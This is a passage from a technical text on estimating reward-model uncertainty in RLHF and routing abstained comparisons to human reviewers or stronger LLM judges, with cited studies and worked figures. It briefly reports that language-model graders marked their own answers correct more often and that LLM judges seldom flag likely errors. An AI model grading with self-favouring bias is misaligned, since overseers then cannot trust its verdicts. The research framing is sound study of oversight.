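One way to estimate the epistemic part is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores for a response vary, but comparing raw scores can be badly misleading. Training fixes only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so, as *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out, a reward model r(x, y) fits the data exactly as well as r(x, y) + C(x), where C(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt x. Two models' scores for the Ramaphosa answer may differ by 10 points even if both models give it the same 82% chance of beating the Zuma answer.

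In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores, which lie on a scale from 1 to 20. The table gives the average variance across the ten models, first for the better response's score and then for the gap between the two responses' scores.

| RewardBench category | Variance of the score | Variance of the gap |
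|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

On reasoning, almost all the variation in scores is an offset shared by both responses, so it cancels when the models compare them. A rejector that used the variance of single scores would abstain more often on reasoning than on chat, even though the models' comparisons vary far more on chat.

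The simplest way around the problem is to calculate the variance of the gap between the two scores instead of the variance of each score. *Helping or Herding?* instead adds a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to (r₁ + r₂)², which pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero. Both models in the example above would then score the answers at about 0.75 and −0.75. Numerical ratings of individual responses would also determine the constant, but they are scarcer than comparisons.

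The last option is a preference model that reads both responses together and outputs only the difference between their rewards. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, argue for this design because it avoids C(x), the arbitrary constant that can be added to every reward for a given prompt. They note that when a model scores responses singly, even infinite data would not determine which value of C(x) it learns. Comparing pairs is an ordinary classification problem, so researchers can use existing uncertainty methods for classifiers.

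### Distance from the training data

Xu and colleagues use one of these methods, the spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP). It estimates how far a comparison lies from the training data. The language model reads the prompt and both responses and produces a vector h of 4,096 numbers. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer of the network can stretch distances, which helps to keep distances between vectors meaningful. A fixed random transformation then turns h into features:

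φ = √(2/D) × cos(Wh + b)

D is the number of features, also 4,096, and W and b are random and stay fixed during training. The raw score gap g is a weighted sum of the features, with weights learned from preference data in the usual way.

After training, the researchers freeze the model and pass through the data once more to build a matrix M, which records which kinds of comparison the data contained:

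M = 0.001 × I + the sum over training pairs of p(1 − p)φφᵀ

I is the identity matrix and p is the model's probability for that pair. For a new comparison, the uncertainty u and the adjusted gap are

u = √(1 + 10 × φᵀM⁻¹φ)

adjusted gap = g / u

Each training pair increases M in the direction of its features, which lowers u for later comparisons with similar features. To see the size of the effect, suppose the training data consisted only of copies of one comparison, and the model scores that comparison again with a raw gap of 1.5.

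| Copies in the training data | u | Adjusted gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 1 | 8.2 | 0.18 | 55% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.54 | 63% |
| 100 | 1.3 | 1.16 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 1.03 | 1.45 | 81% |

The two cases with p = 0.5 now look different. The poems have a raw gap near zero, and their u is near 1 if the training data contained plenty of poetry. The proofs should have a high u regardless of their raw gap.

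In practice u varies much less than in this example. Only 58 of the 2,985 comparisons in RewardBench had a u above 1.45. Dividing a raw gap of 4 by 1.45 still leaves a probability of 94%, so that verdict would pass a threshold on the adjusted probability. Developers who want to catch unfamiliar comparisons have to set a separate threshold on u, as Xu and colleagues do when they route comparisons to an LLM judge.

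The measure helps predict errors, since the preference model's accuracy fell as u rose on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. On average, u was also higher on these benchmarks than on the training dataset. The model with the SNGP head scored 87.3% on RewardBench, slightly below the 87.7% of an ordinary preference model. A larger drawback is the computation needed to compare pairs. The researchers judge each pair in both orders to remove the effect of order, so 4 responses need 12 passes through the model. A group of 64 would need 4,032 passes, compared with 64 for an ordinary reward model.

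SNGP misses errors on inputs that resemble its training data. M depends on which comparisons were in that data but hardly at all on whether their labels were right, so a thousand mislabelled pairs lower u about as much as a thousand correctly labelled ones. The method also depends on h, so if the network produces similar vectors for an unfamiliar proof and a familiar one, u will be low for both.

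### Disagreement between reward models

An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty more directly, by training K reward models that differ in their random starting weights and sometimes in their training data. Its score is the mean of the K scores, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation:

u = √(the sum of (rₖ − r̄)² / (K − 1))

For the reasons above, rₖ should be a gap or a centred score. If the ten gaps for a pair of proofs range from −3 to 3, the training data did not settle the comparison, and random differences in training determined which proof each model scored higher. If all ten gaps are near zero, as they should be for the poems, the models consistently score the pair as close.

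Training and running K full models takes K times as much compute as using one. To reduce this, the models can share one language model and train only K small scoring networks on top of it, or K sets of low-rank adapters (LoRA), which change a small fraction of the weights. Monte Carlo dropout trains a single model and runs it K times, switching off random parts each time. The more weights the models share, the less their scores tend to differ. Even separately trained models can give nearly the same wrong score, and the standard deviation is then close to zero.

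### Scores with a spread

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM), train one model to output two numbers for each response, a mean score m and a standard deviation s. The probability that the first response is better is the average of σ(z), with z drawn from a normal distribution that has mean m₁ − m₂ and variance s₁² + s₂². If m₁ − m₂ is 1.5 and both standard deviations are zero, the probability is 82%. With the same difference in means and a combined standard deviation of 2, it falls to about 72%.

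Nobody labels the spread s, so the model has to learn it from the labellers' choices. When the chosen response has the higher mean, a smaller spread raises the probability the model gives to that choice, and when it has the lower mean, a larger spread does. Contradictory labels should therefore keep s large. But comparisons are weak evidence about s, because different gaps and spreads can give the same probability. For example, a gap of 0.93 between the means with no spread also gives 72%. When the means are equal, the probability is one half for every value of s. The estimate of s therefore depends heavily on how the network generalises from other pairs.

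Sun and colleagues do not use s itself as the uncertainty, because a wide distribution may still be far from all the others. They measure the overlap between two distributions with the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

overlap = √(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) × exp(−(m₁ − m₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)))

The overlap between two responses' reward distributions is 1 when the distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they separate. If both standard deviations are 1, the overlap is 0.75 when the means differ by 1.5 and 0.01 when they differ by 6. A response's uncertainty is its average overlap with many other responses, including responses to other prompts.

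That last step brings back the prompt constant. Adding C(x) to every mean score for one prompt changes no preference, but it changes how much those scores overlap with scores for other prompts, and therefore the reported uncertainty. The measure also assigns low uncertainty to a response whose score is far from all others. This is a serious weakness when training a policy, because optimisation favours responses with mistakenly extreme scores.

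The researchers tested the measure in two ways. First, they reversed a growing share of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, as expected, because the labels become more consistent again once most are reversed. Second, they applied the model to mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese, and its uncertainty was higher on each than on ordinary chat. An ensemble of five reward models showed neither pattern clearly, but its uncertainty was the standard deviation of the raw scores, which prompt constants may have dominated.

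The first test is good evidence that PURM detects label noise, but the second is weaker evidence that it detects unfamiliar text. The second test measured a dataset's uncertainty as the average overlap among its own responses, so a collection of similar texts with similar scores would look uncertain even if the training data covered the subject well. *RewardUQ* classifies models that predict a mean and a variance as measuring aleatoric uncertainty, and nothing in PURM's training loss makes s grow with distance from the training data.

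PURM uses about a fifth of the compute of the five-model ensemble and is nearly as accurate on RewardBench (84.2% against 84.8%), but it doesn't apply to preference models that read both responses together. Where several people have labelled each response, developers can train a reward model to learn the spread of scores from their disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained models that output a distribution of scores and learn from every annotator's label. These models distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones better than standard reward models did, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

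### Intervals around a rating

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (UARM; Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to predict a range for the rating that a person would give. The model outputs a series of quantiles, such as the value that 10% of ratings fall below and the value that 90% fall below. It learns them with the pinball loss, which penalizes predictions that are too low and too high by different amounts. For the 90% quantile, a prediction one point too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and a prediction one point too high adds 0.1. The total loss is therefore lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the prediction. The middle quantile is the response's score.

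Intervals built from learned quantiles can be too narrow, so the method corrects them with conformal prediction, which uses held-out ratings to decide how wide they must be. The quantiles divide the rating scale into bins that should each contain the same share of ratings. For each held-out response, the method finds the smallest number of bins for which the narrowest block of that many adjacent bins contains the actual rating. With 999 held-out ratings and a 90% target, it takes the 900th smallest of these numbers. Each new response then gets the narrowest block of that many bins as its interval, and the width of the interval is its uncertainty.

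If new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, then on average at least 90% of their ratings will fall inside their intervals. Coverage, the share of ratings that fall inside, may still be much lower for some kinds of response. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger result, that coverage approaches 90% for almost every individual response as data accumulates. Their proof requires that the learned quantiles converge to the true ones and that the distribution of ratings for each response has a single peak. A poem that half of readers rate 1 and half rate 5 fails the second condition because its ratings have two peaks.

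The experiments measured how well UARM predicted ratings on the half of each test set where its intervals were narrowest. On HelpSteer, a set of helpfulness ratings, its average error was 0.42 points, compared with 0.60 for a baseline that had no uncertainty estimates and was tested on random halves. UARM also beat twelve other methods on all three datasets. But each method made its own predictions and ranked them by confidence, so part of UARM's lead may come from better predictions. The datasets were fixed, so the results do not show how the intervals behave while a policy changes.

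UARM needs only one model, but it requires numerical ratings and reserves a fifth of the training data for calibration. A wide interval can mean that people disagree or that the model predicts badly, and the width alone doesn't show which. The interval won't necessarily widen on the unfamiliar proofs, and the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to them because the held-out responses included nothing like them.

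### Comparing the methods

Each of these papers tests its own method, and they use different data. *RewardUQ* tests four methods with the same procedure: an ensemble of 20 small scoring networks, an ensemble of 8 LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 passes, and a Bayesian linear head. It does not test SNGP, PURM or UARM, though the Bayesian head is closely related to SNGP because both derive uncertainty from a matrix of training examples.

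Each method gives a response the interval r ± βu, where β is a constant. A comparison counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. The main metric rewards confident correct verdicts and penalises confident wrong ones:

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong verdicts, and CT and CF are the confident ones among them. Suppose a model gets 100 of 110 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and 10 wrong, 2 of them confidently. Its score is 40/102 − 2/30, or about 0.33. If it abstained whenever it was not confident, its coverage would be 38% and its selective risk 4.8%.

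A second group of metrics measures calibration. One compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, and another checks whether the intervals' upper limits fall below those frequencies. Very wide intervals pass the second check easily.

The researchers started from general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork models with up to 8 billion, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They used each method to train models on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, then tested the models on RewardBench. They used the LoRA and dropout methods only on models with 4 billion parameters or fewer because these methods required too much computation for larger ones.

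The Bayesian head scored best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on one training dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the small networks work from a frozen language model's representation of the text, and they did much better when that model had already been trained to judge preferences. With general models, they did worse than the LoRA and dropout methods, which can adapt the representation. Gains diminished as models grew. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, since confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct verdicts rose.

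The practical lesson for developers is to start from a good reward model before choosing an elaborate uncertainty method. The evidence is limited to one benchmark, and none of the tests included reinforcement learning. Another limitation is that the study builds its intervals from the uncertainty of single responses. It includes the centring penalty for the ensembles and describes it as crucial and often overlooked, but part of the problem remains in the Bayesian head. The head's matrix contains only differences between two responses to the same prompt, so whatever the responses share cancels out, and more data can't reduce the uncertainty about it.

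### Choosing a measure for the remedy

The right measure of uncertainty depends on what happens after the model abstains. In the earlier example, a human review costs $2 and a wrong verdict costs $10. Readers are evenly split on the poems, so one more reader will agree with the next only half the time. The expected loss stays at $5, and the $2 is wasted. A mathematician who is right about the proofs 95% of the time cuts the expected loss from $5 to $0.50.

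For unfamiliar cases, developers need a measure that tracks the limits of the training data, such as SNGP's u or the variance of an ensemble's gaps. They also need an evaluator who knows more than the reward model, which could be a specialist, a stronger LLM judge or, for some proofs, an automatic proof checker. Xu and colleagues use u alone to decide which cases go to a judge, because they expect a judge to add little where people disagree.

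For noisy cases, the better measures are a calibrated probability near one half on familiar material, or a spread learned from many people's labels. The remedy is to record a tie or to collect more opinions. A handful is too few, because four people will all agree about an evenly split pair one time in eight. Even with 25 labels, the standard error of the observed share preferring one response is 10 percentage points.

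*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for reinforcement learning agents that are not language models. It estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement within an ensemble of networks that predict future reward, and aleatoric uncertainty from repeated human ratings of the same action.

When a reward model measures both unfamiliarity and likely disagreement among experts, it makes sense to check for unfamiliarity first. A model that has never seen proofs in a field can't reliably predict whether experts would disagree about them, any more than it can reliably judge which proof is better. A tie is the right label only if the mathematician finds that both proofs are valid and that the choice between them is a matter of taste.

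## Sending abstentions to human reviewers

A comparison on which the reward model abstains is worth sending to a person only if the person is more likely than the model to be right, and by enough to justify the review. Chow's rule with a fixed penalty for abstaining treats every reviewer as equally reliable on every case. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) proposed an alternative called learning to defer, which aims to minimise the combined errors of the model and the human decision-maker.

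### The deferral rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the best system defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about that particular case. If reviews also have a cost, the model should defer when

model's error probability > reviewer's error probability + cost of review

with the cost expressed as a fraction of the damage done by one wrong verdict. As *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) allows, this cost can vary between cases, since a long proof takes more time to check than a short poem.

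In the earlier example, a review cost $2 and a wrong verdict $10, so an infallible reviewer was worth consulting whenever the model's error probability exceeded 20%. If the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold rises to 30%.

A reviewer's error rate also varies between comparisons, and those that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. Suppose reviewers err on 10% of the medium-confidence comparisons in the four-band example and on 40% of the low-confidence ones.

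| Band | Comparisons | Model's errors | Reviewers' errors | Errors removed | Removed per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 200 | 50 (25%) | 20 (10%) | 30 | 15 |
| Low | 100 | 45 (45%) | 40 (40%) | 5 | 5 |

A team that can afford 100 reviews removes 5 errors if it starts with the most uncertain comparisons, the low band, and 15 if it reviews only the medium band. A review saves $0.50 on average in the low band and $1.50 in the medium band. At $1 per review, only the medium band is worth reviewing, and at $2 neither band is. These figures assume that the model's verdict would stand without a review. A developer could also drop the low-band comparisons from training.

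People can be much less accurate on the cases a model defers to them than on cases in general. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) built a system that decides whether a photograph from an automatic wildlife camera contains an animal, and defers when it is unsure. Individual volunteers were right on 96% of a general set of images, but 198 people recruited online were right on only 58% of 80 deferred images. The comparison is imperfect, because the two groups differed and the researchers chose the 80 images so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Still, a developer who assumed 96% accuracy on the deferred images would have trusted the reviews far too much.

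To apply the rule, developers need a set of cases with both a reviewer's verdict and a trusted answer. They can train a second model to predict when reviewers are right, then compare its estimate with the reward model's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag point out that, with this approach, a model trained without regard to the expert may use its limited capacity on cases the expert will handle anyway. Their method instead trains one model with an extra output for "defer". If the two possible verdicts have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and the expert is right with probability 0.90, the ideal outputs are these three numbers divided by their sum, which gives 39%, 13% and 47%. The largest is "defer", so the expert decides. Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on images, offensive language and chest X-rays, but not on reward models.

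Collecting the reviewers' verdicts also takes up reviewing time, which most work on deferral ignores, according to *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025). With preferences, there may also be no trusted answer. The nearest substitute is the majority view of a larger panel, but when opinion on two poems is evenly split, that majority is close to random.

### Routing uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

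Xu and colleagues tested the simpler approach of sending the most uncertain comparisons to a second evaluator, without estimating how reliable it would be on each one. The second evaluator was DeepSeek-R1, an LLM judge that reasons in writing before giving a verdict. No person reviewed the withheld comparisons.

The researchers trained a preference model with 8 billion parameters on 6,766 human-labelled comparisons. For each new comparison, the model gave a verdict and an uncertainty u, based on distance from the training data. If u was above a threshold, the comparison went to DeepSeek-R1, which named a winner or declared a tie. DeepSeek-R1 is much more accurate than the preference model, so sending it any comparisons should help. As a control, the researchers therefore also sent it the same number of comparisons chosen at random.

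The table shows accuracy averaged over each benchmark's categories. With no routing, the preference model scored 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.3% and 88.1% when it judged everything.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Most uncertain sent | Random sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
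| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Choosing which comparisons to send to the judge by uncertainty worked better than choosing at random at every threshold. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42.5% gained 4.3 of the 5 points available from sending everything, while random routing gained 1.8. On RM-Bench, at the largest share sent, uncertainty routing gained 13.9 of the 20.1 points available and random routing gained 9.1.

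Unlike in the averages, random routing did better in RewardBench's safety category at the two largest shares, by 1.6 points when the judge received 42.5% of comparisons (91.6% against 90.0%). It did worse on RM-Bench's safety questions, so this exception may be due to chance. Still, ranking all comparisons together can neglect an important category, and developers can guard against this by reserving part of the review budget for that category.

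Uncertain comparisons also took longer to judge. When 24.1% of RewardBench was routed to the judge, the whole evaluation took 540 seconds if the routed comparisons were the most uncertain ones and 361 seconds if they were chosen at random. Human reviewers would probably be slower on uncertain cases too, which would raise the cost of review in the deferral rule.

The researchers then used the system to train a policy on 19,456 prompts. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt, giving six pairs per prompt and about 117,000 pairs in total. The training algorithm, RLOO, is similar to GRPO. It calculates a response's advantage as its average score difference from the other three, so a preference model can provide these differences without scoring each response separately. When DeepSeek-R1 judged a pair, its verdict counted as a score difference of 2, 0 or −2.

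The improvements in the trained policy were much smaller. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, the policy's win rate against an older GPT-4 was 24.5% before training and 28.1% after training with the preference model alone. Routing the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to the stronger judge raised it to 29.8%, while routing a similar share at random gave 28.5%. Each figure has a margin of about plus or minus two points, so these differences could be noise. Routing 6.4% of pairs at random gave 26.5%, which is lower than with no routing, although the judge is more accurate than the preference model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate adjusted for response length was 25.4% without routing and between 26.3% and 26.5% with it. The experiment is good evidence that the preference model's uncertainty can be used to select comparisons a stronger judge can correct, but it is weak evidence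 that correcting them produces a better policy.

Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain comparisons to people as a future extension. The smallest of their routed sets contained 7,668 pairs. At three minutes each, one person would need about 383 hours, or nearly ten working weeks, to review them. The largest set, with 21,363 pairs, would take 1,068 hours. This was a small training run on eight GPUs, so a developer training a frontier model could have people review only a far smaller share of comparisons.

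### Predicting which labels people should give

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the deferral rule by predicting the benefit of human labels before assigning them. Its system, HyPER, divides the comparisons in a training set between people and a language model. It does this once, before training the reward model, so it does not depend on the reward model abstaining.

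The researchers first collected MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, each labelled by both crowdworkers and GPT-4. This let them build many mixtures of human and GPT-4 labels, train a reward model on each and record its RewardBench score. Miranda (2024) explains in *Hybrid preferences*, a summary for the research institute Ai2, that they then described each mixture by counting how many of its human-labelled comparisons had certain features, such as a long prompt or two similar responses. They fitted a quadratic regression to predict the score from these counts. Its squared terms allow the predicted benefit of further human labels for one kind of comparison to shrink or turn negative. For a new dataset, HyPER simulates many mixtures and picks the one with the highest predicted score, without training a reward model on each.

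Reward models trained on the selected mixtures did 7–13% better on RewardBench than models trained only on human labels or only on GPT-4's. The gain was 2–3% when the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of several responses. On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels outperformed the fully human-labelled dataset, so replacing GPT-4's labels with crowdworkers' on some comparisons made the reward model worse.

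People helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the language model. The four-band example has the same pattern, with more errors removed in the medium band than in the low one.

That middle range depends on who the reviewers are. Specialists might help most on complex prompts that were too hard for the crowdworkers. HyPER also learns what raises RewardBench scores, so it would undervalue human labels for any quality that RewardBench does not measure. A developer could replace the benchmark with a set of carefully reviewed comparisons from the intended use, but would have to train many reward models on different mixtures to refit the regression.

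### When raters do not abstain

All of this assumes that the automatic rater flags at least some of its likely errors. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM judges may almost never do so when they can abstain only by choosing an "abstain" label. Ten physicians and nine language models graded answers to 3,800 medical exam questions, with five answers per question, all written by language models. The raters could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it.

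Physicians abstained more on questions they rated harder. Their median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest group to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine language models abstained on no more than 0.51% of answers, and two of them, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, gave a definite verdict on all 19,000.

These two were also the most accurate. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians graded, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' consensus on 87.8% of answers, nearly the same as the 88.3% agreement between an individual physician and the other nine. By the physicians' standard, about one in eight of its verdicts was wrong. A review queue of its abstentions would have been empty, so reviewers would have seen none of these errors.

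Abstaining more often did not make the other models more useful. The two smallest, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, were the least accurate of the nine. They abstained on 6.4% and 4.2% of answers, respectively, but Qwen3-4B abstained slightly less often on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

The study did not test whether the models' probabilities could have identified their errors. The researchers told raters to abstain when they lacked expertise, not when their chance of error passed some limit, and ran the models with little or no reasoning. A threshold on a calibrated confidence measure, like those in the cascades described earlier, might have found some of the errors. For this reason, Philipp and colleagues recommend checking whether errors are concentrated among withheld cases before relying on abstention for safety. A low abstention rate alone does not show that a rater is reliable.

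In the study, four of the five models that graded their own answers marked them correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than models from other families did. A developer who sends cases the reward model abstains on to a stronger LLM judge should therefore prefer a judge from a different model family than the policy.

### Running a review queue

Noisy and unfamiliar comparisons need separate queues because they call for different reviewers. In a single queue sorted by p, poems on which opinion is evenly split would take up specialists' time, and unfamiliar proofs might reach reviewers who cannot follow them.

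Adding reviewers only when the first ones disagree saves labour. In the medical study, two physicians graded each of 3,600 questions, and a third graded the questions where at least one answer still had no majority. Of the 18,000 answers, 2,770 had no majority after two ratings, and the third rating produced one for 92% of these. This method works well for questions of fact, but it can mislead for poems, because a third vote always breaks a one-to-one split even if the wider public is evenly divided. For matters of taste, developers should keep the individual votes and train on their proportions instead of the majority choice.

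Reviewers usually shouldn't see the reward model's guess. Bondi and colleagues showed each participant deferred images under four conditions, with or without the AI's prediction and with or without a note that the AI had deferred. Participants were most accurate, at 61.9%, when they saw only the note, compared with 58.4% when they saw neither. Seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the AI had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it had misclassified. The researchers think the note may have made people concentrate harder. They doubt that the exact pattern will hold for other tasks or for experts.

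In medicine, telling people about the abstention had a less welcome effect. For *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients who might have any of three conditions. On the diagnoses the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time with no AI and 50% when they saw its wrong predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" recovered part of the loss. But patients who needed treatment went untreated more often when clinicians saw the message than when they worked without AI.

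Reviewers of preference comparisons might likewise declare more ties when told that the reward model abstained. Developers can test for this by giving the same comparisons to two groups of reviewers and telling only one group about the abstentions. Mixing in comparisons that the reward model accepted would stop reviewers from assuming that every case in the queue is difficult. The error rate used in the deferral rule should come from reviewers working with the actual interface.

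Delay is a harder problem in reinforcement learning, because the policy needs a reward before its next update. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, each batch had 256 prompts and 1,536 pairs. At the lowest routing rate, about 100 pairs per batch went to DeepSeek-R1, which could accept 200 requests a minute. Ten people taking three minutes per pair would need half an hour for each batch. Over the 76 batches of the run, training would stop for 38 hours, even if reviewers were available day and night. Training could instead continue with a fallback reward, or use a stronger LLM judge for the update and save the human labels for retraining, where they can arrive hours or days late.

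With a fixed budget, developers should rank cases by how much each minute of review is expected to reduce errors. Bondi and colleagues solved a simpler version of this problem. They capped the share of images sent to people and searched for the range of AI scores where deferring gave the highest combined accuracy. They chose a rate of 1%, which would give conservation staff about 1,000 images to check each month instead of 109,000, and at most three hours of work instead of 302.

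Xu and colleagues propose adjusting the threshold during training so that requests stay within the judge's capacity. The same approach would keep a human queue at a constant length. But if the policy begins to write unfamiliar responses, more comparisons exceed the threshold, and raising it to shorten the queue means accepting more doubtful verdicts just as the reward model is becoming less reliable. A safer approach is to keep the threshold fixed, review as many withheld cases as the budget allows, and record how many go unreviewed. A growing backlog is a reason to pause training and update the reward model.

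### Retraining the reward model

A reviewer's verdict corrects one comparison, and retraining on it can extend the correction to similar ones. Retraining also addresses the drift described at the start, because the withheld comparisons contain the policy's recent responses. Active learning means choosing which examples to label to improve a model. For instance, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) estimates the uncertainty in a reward model's small final layer and uses it to select comparisons for people to label.

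The way developers add the new labels can matter as much as the labels themselves. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a separate project from the routing experiment, started with comparisons labelled by a general language model and corrected a small share of them in rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the current labels.
2. Sort the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with the labels it was trained on. Where it still disagrees, the label is probably wrong.
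3. Send some of the comparisons with weak agreement or disagreement to people. Where the reward model disagrees most strongly, reverse the label without asking anyone.
4. Build the next training set from the human-labelled comparisons, each repeated four times, and from comparisons with strong agreement. Leave out many of the doubtful ones.

On a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, GPT-4o's labels were right 74.7% of the time. After humans labeled 6% of the data, the reward model was right on 89.6% of new comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after humans labeled 7% of the data.

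Another test started from a weaker model's labels, left out the repetition in step 4 and kept the doubtful comparisons. After five rounds on the conversations, accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 75.7% with no human labels and 87.7% with the full method. A few thousand reviewed cases can have almost no effect if developers simply add them to a much larger set of unreliable labels. Collecting labels in rounds also helped, by up to 4.2 points over collecting them all at once, but *RLTHF* found no clear benefit from many small batches and recommends about two.

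These results probably overstate what real reviewers would achieve. The "human" labels came from existing datasets, but the researchers first trained a reward model on all the labels and reversed those that didn't match its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels for conversations and 20% for summaries. The resulting labels are more consistent than people's actual choices, so they are easier for another reward model to learn.

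Developers can also reduce drift without new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the original comparisons but give each one the weight

w = (current probability of response 1 × current probability of response 2) / (original probability of response 1 × original probability of response 2)

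If the policy is now twice as likely to write each of the two responses, the comparison counts four times as much. This makes the old data resemble the policy's current output, and in their experiments reweighting produced better policies for summarisation and chat than standard RLHF. But a few comparisons can get very large weights, which makes the estimates unstable. If the original data contained hardly any responses of the kind the policy now writes, reweighting helps little, and human review of new responses is more useful.

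### Selection bias in the reviewed cases

If people label only withheld cases, their labels give a distorted picture of the reward model's errors. In the four-band example with 70% coverage, the 300 withheld comparisons contain 95 errors. If the reviewers are always right, a developer looking only at their results would see an error rate of 32%, when the true rate over all 1,000 comparisons is 14.1%. The reviews also give no information about the 46 errors among the accepted verdicts. For example, if the reward model confidently favours apologies, reviewers never see the affected comparisons, and retraining on their labels may leave the flaw in place.

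The distortion can be corrected if every comparison has some chance of review and the developer knows that chance. Suppose people review all 300 withheld comparisons and a random 10% of the 700 accepted ones. The 70 extra reviews should find about 4.6 errors, and each counts ten times because only one in ten accepted comparisons is reviewed. Adding these 46 errors to the 95 found among the withheld comparisons gives an estimate of 141 errors in 1,000, which is the true figure. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, 2008) uses weights of this kind to correct the training of classifiers. Random checks of accepted verdicts, or audits, are also the main way to find errors that the reward model does not flag.

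The weights become more complicated when developers choose comparisons one at a time from a shrinking pool. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive the weight for the m-th of M labels drawn from a pool of N comparisons:

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

Here q is the probability of choosing that comparison at that step. If the choice is uniformly random, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. If the comparison was twice as likely to be chosen as it would have been at random, and M is small relative to N, the weight is about one half. The correction fails if some comparisons can't be selected, as happens under a strict threshold. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random with a small probability and following the usual strategy the rest of the time.

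Corrected weights are right for measuring error, but they may not improve training. Farquhar and colleagues found that they helped with linear regression, where every example affects the whole model. With neural networks they were often useless or harmful, because focusing on informative examples can help a flexible model generalise. *RLTHF* does the opposite of the correction and counts its selected human labels four times, though it combines them with many comparisons on which the reward model was confident. Developers can reasonably try both approaches and compare the results on a random sample of labelled comparisons.

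They need such a sample anyway to recalibrate the abstention threshold after retraining. They cannot use the reviewed cases for this, because those cases are mostly difficult and the retrained model has already learned from them.

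## What reward the policy receives when the reward model abstains

Human reviewers may take hours to judge a response that the reward model abstained on, but the training algorithm has to compute its next update within minutes. It needs either a reward for every response or a rule for leaving some out. Training with a reward model that abstains therefore always involves a fallback, even if nobody chose one. For example, if the training code stores a missing score as zero, the policy receives a reward of zero whenever the reward model abstains.

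### How the fallback changes a whole group

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt. The reward model scores three of them 1, 0.6 and 0.2 and abstains on the fourth. The table shows each response's advantage under three fallbacks, before any division by the group's standard deviation.

| Reward for the withheld response | Scored 1 | Scored 0.6 | Scored 0.2 | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
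| 0 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| 0.6, the mean of the scored responses | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 1, from a human reviewer | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0.30 |

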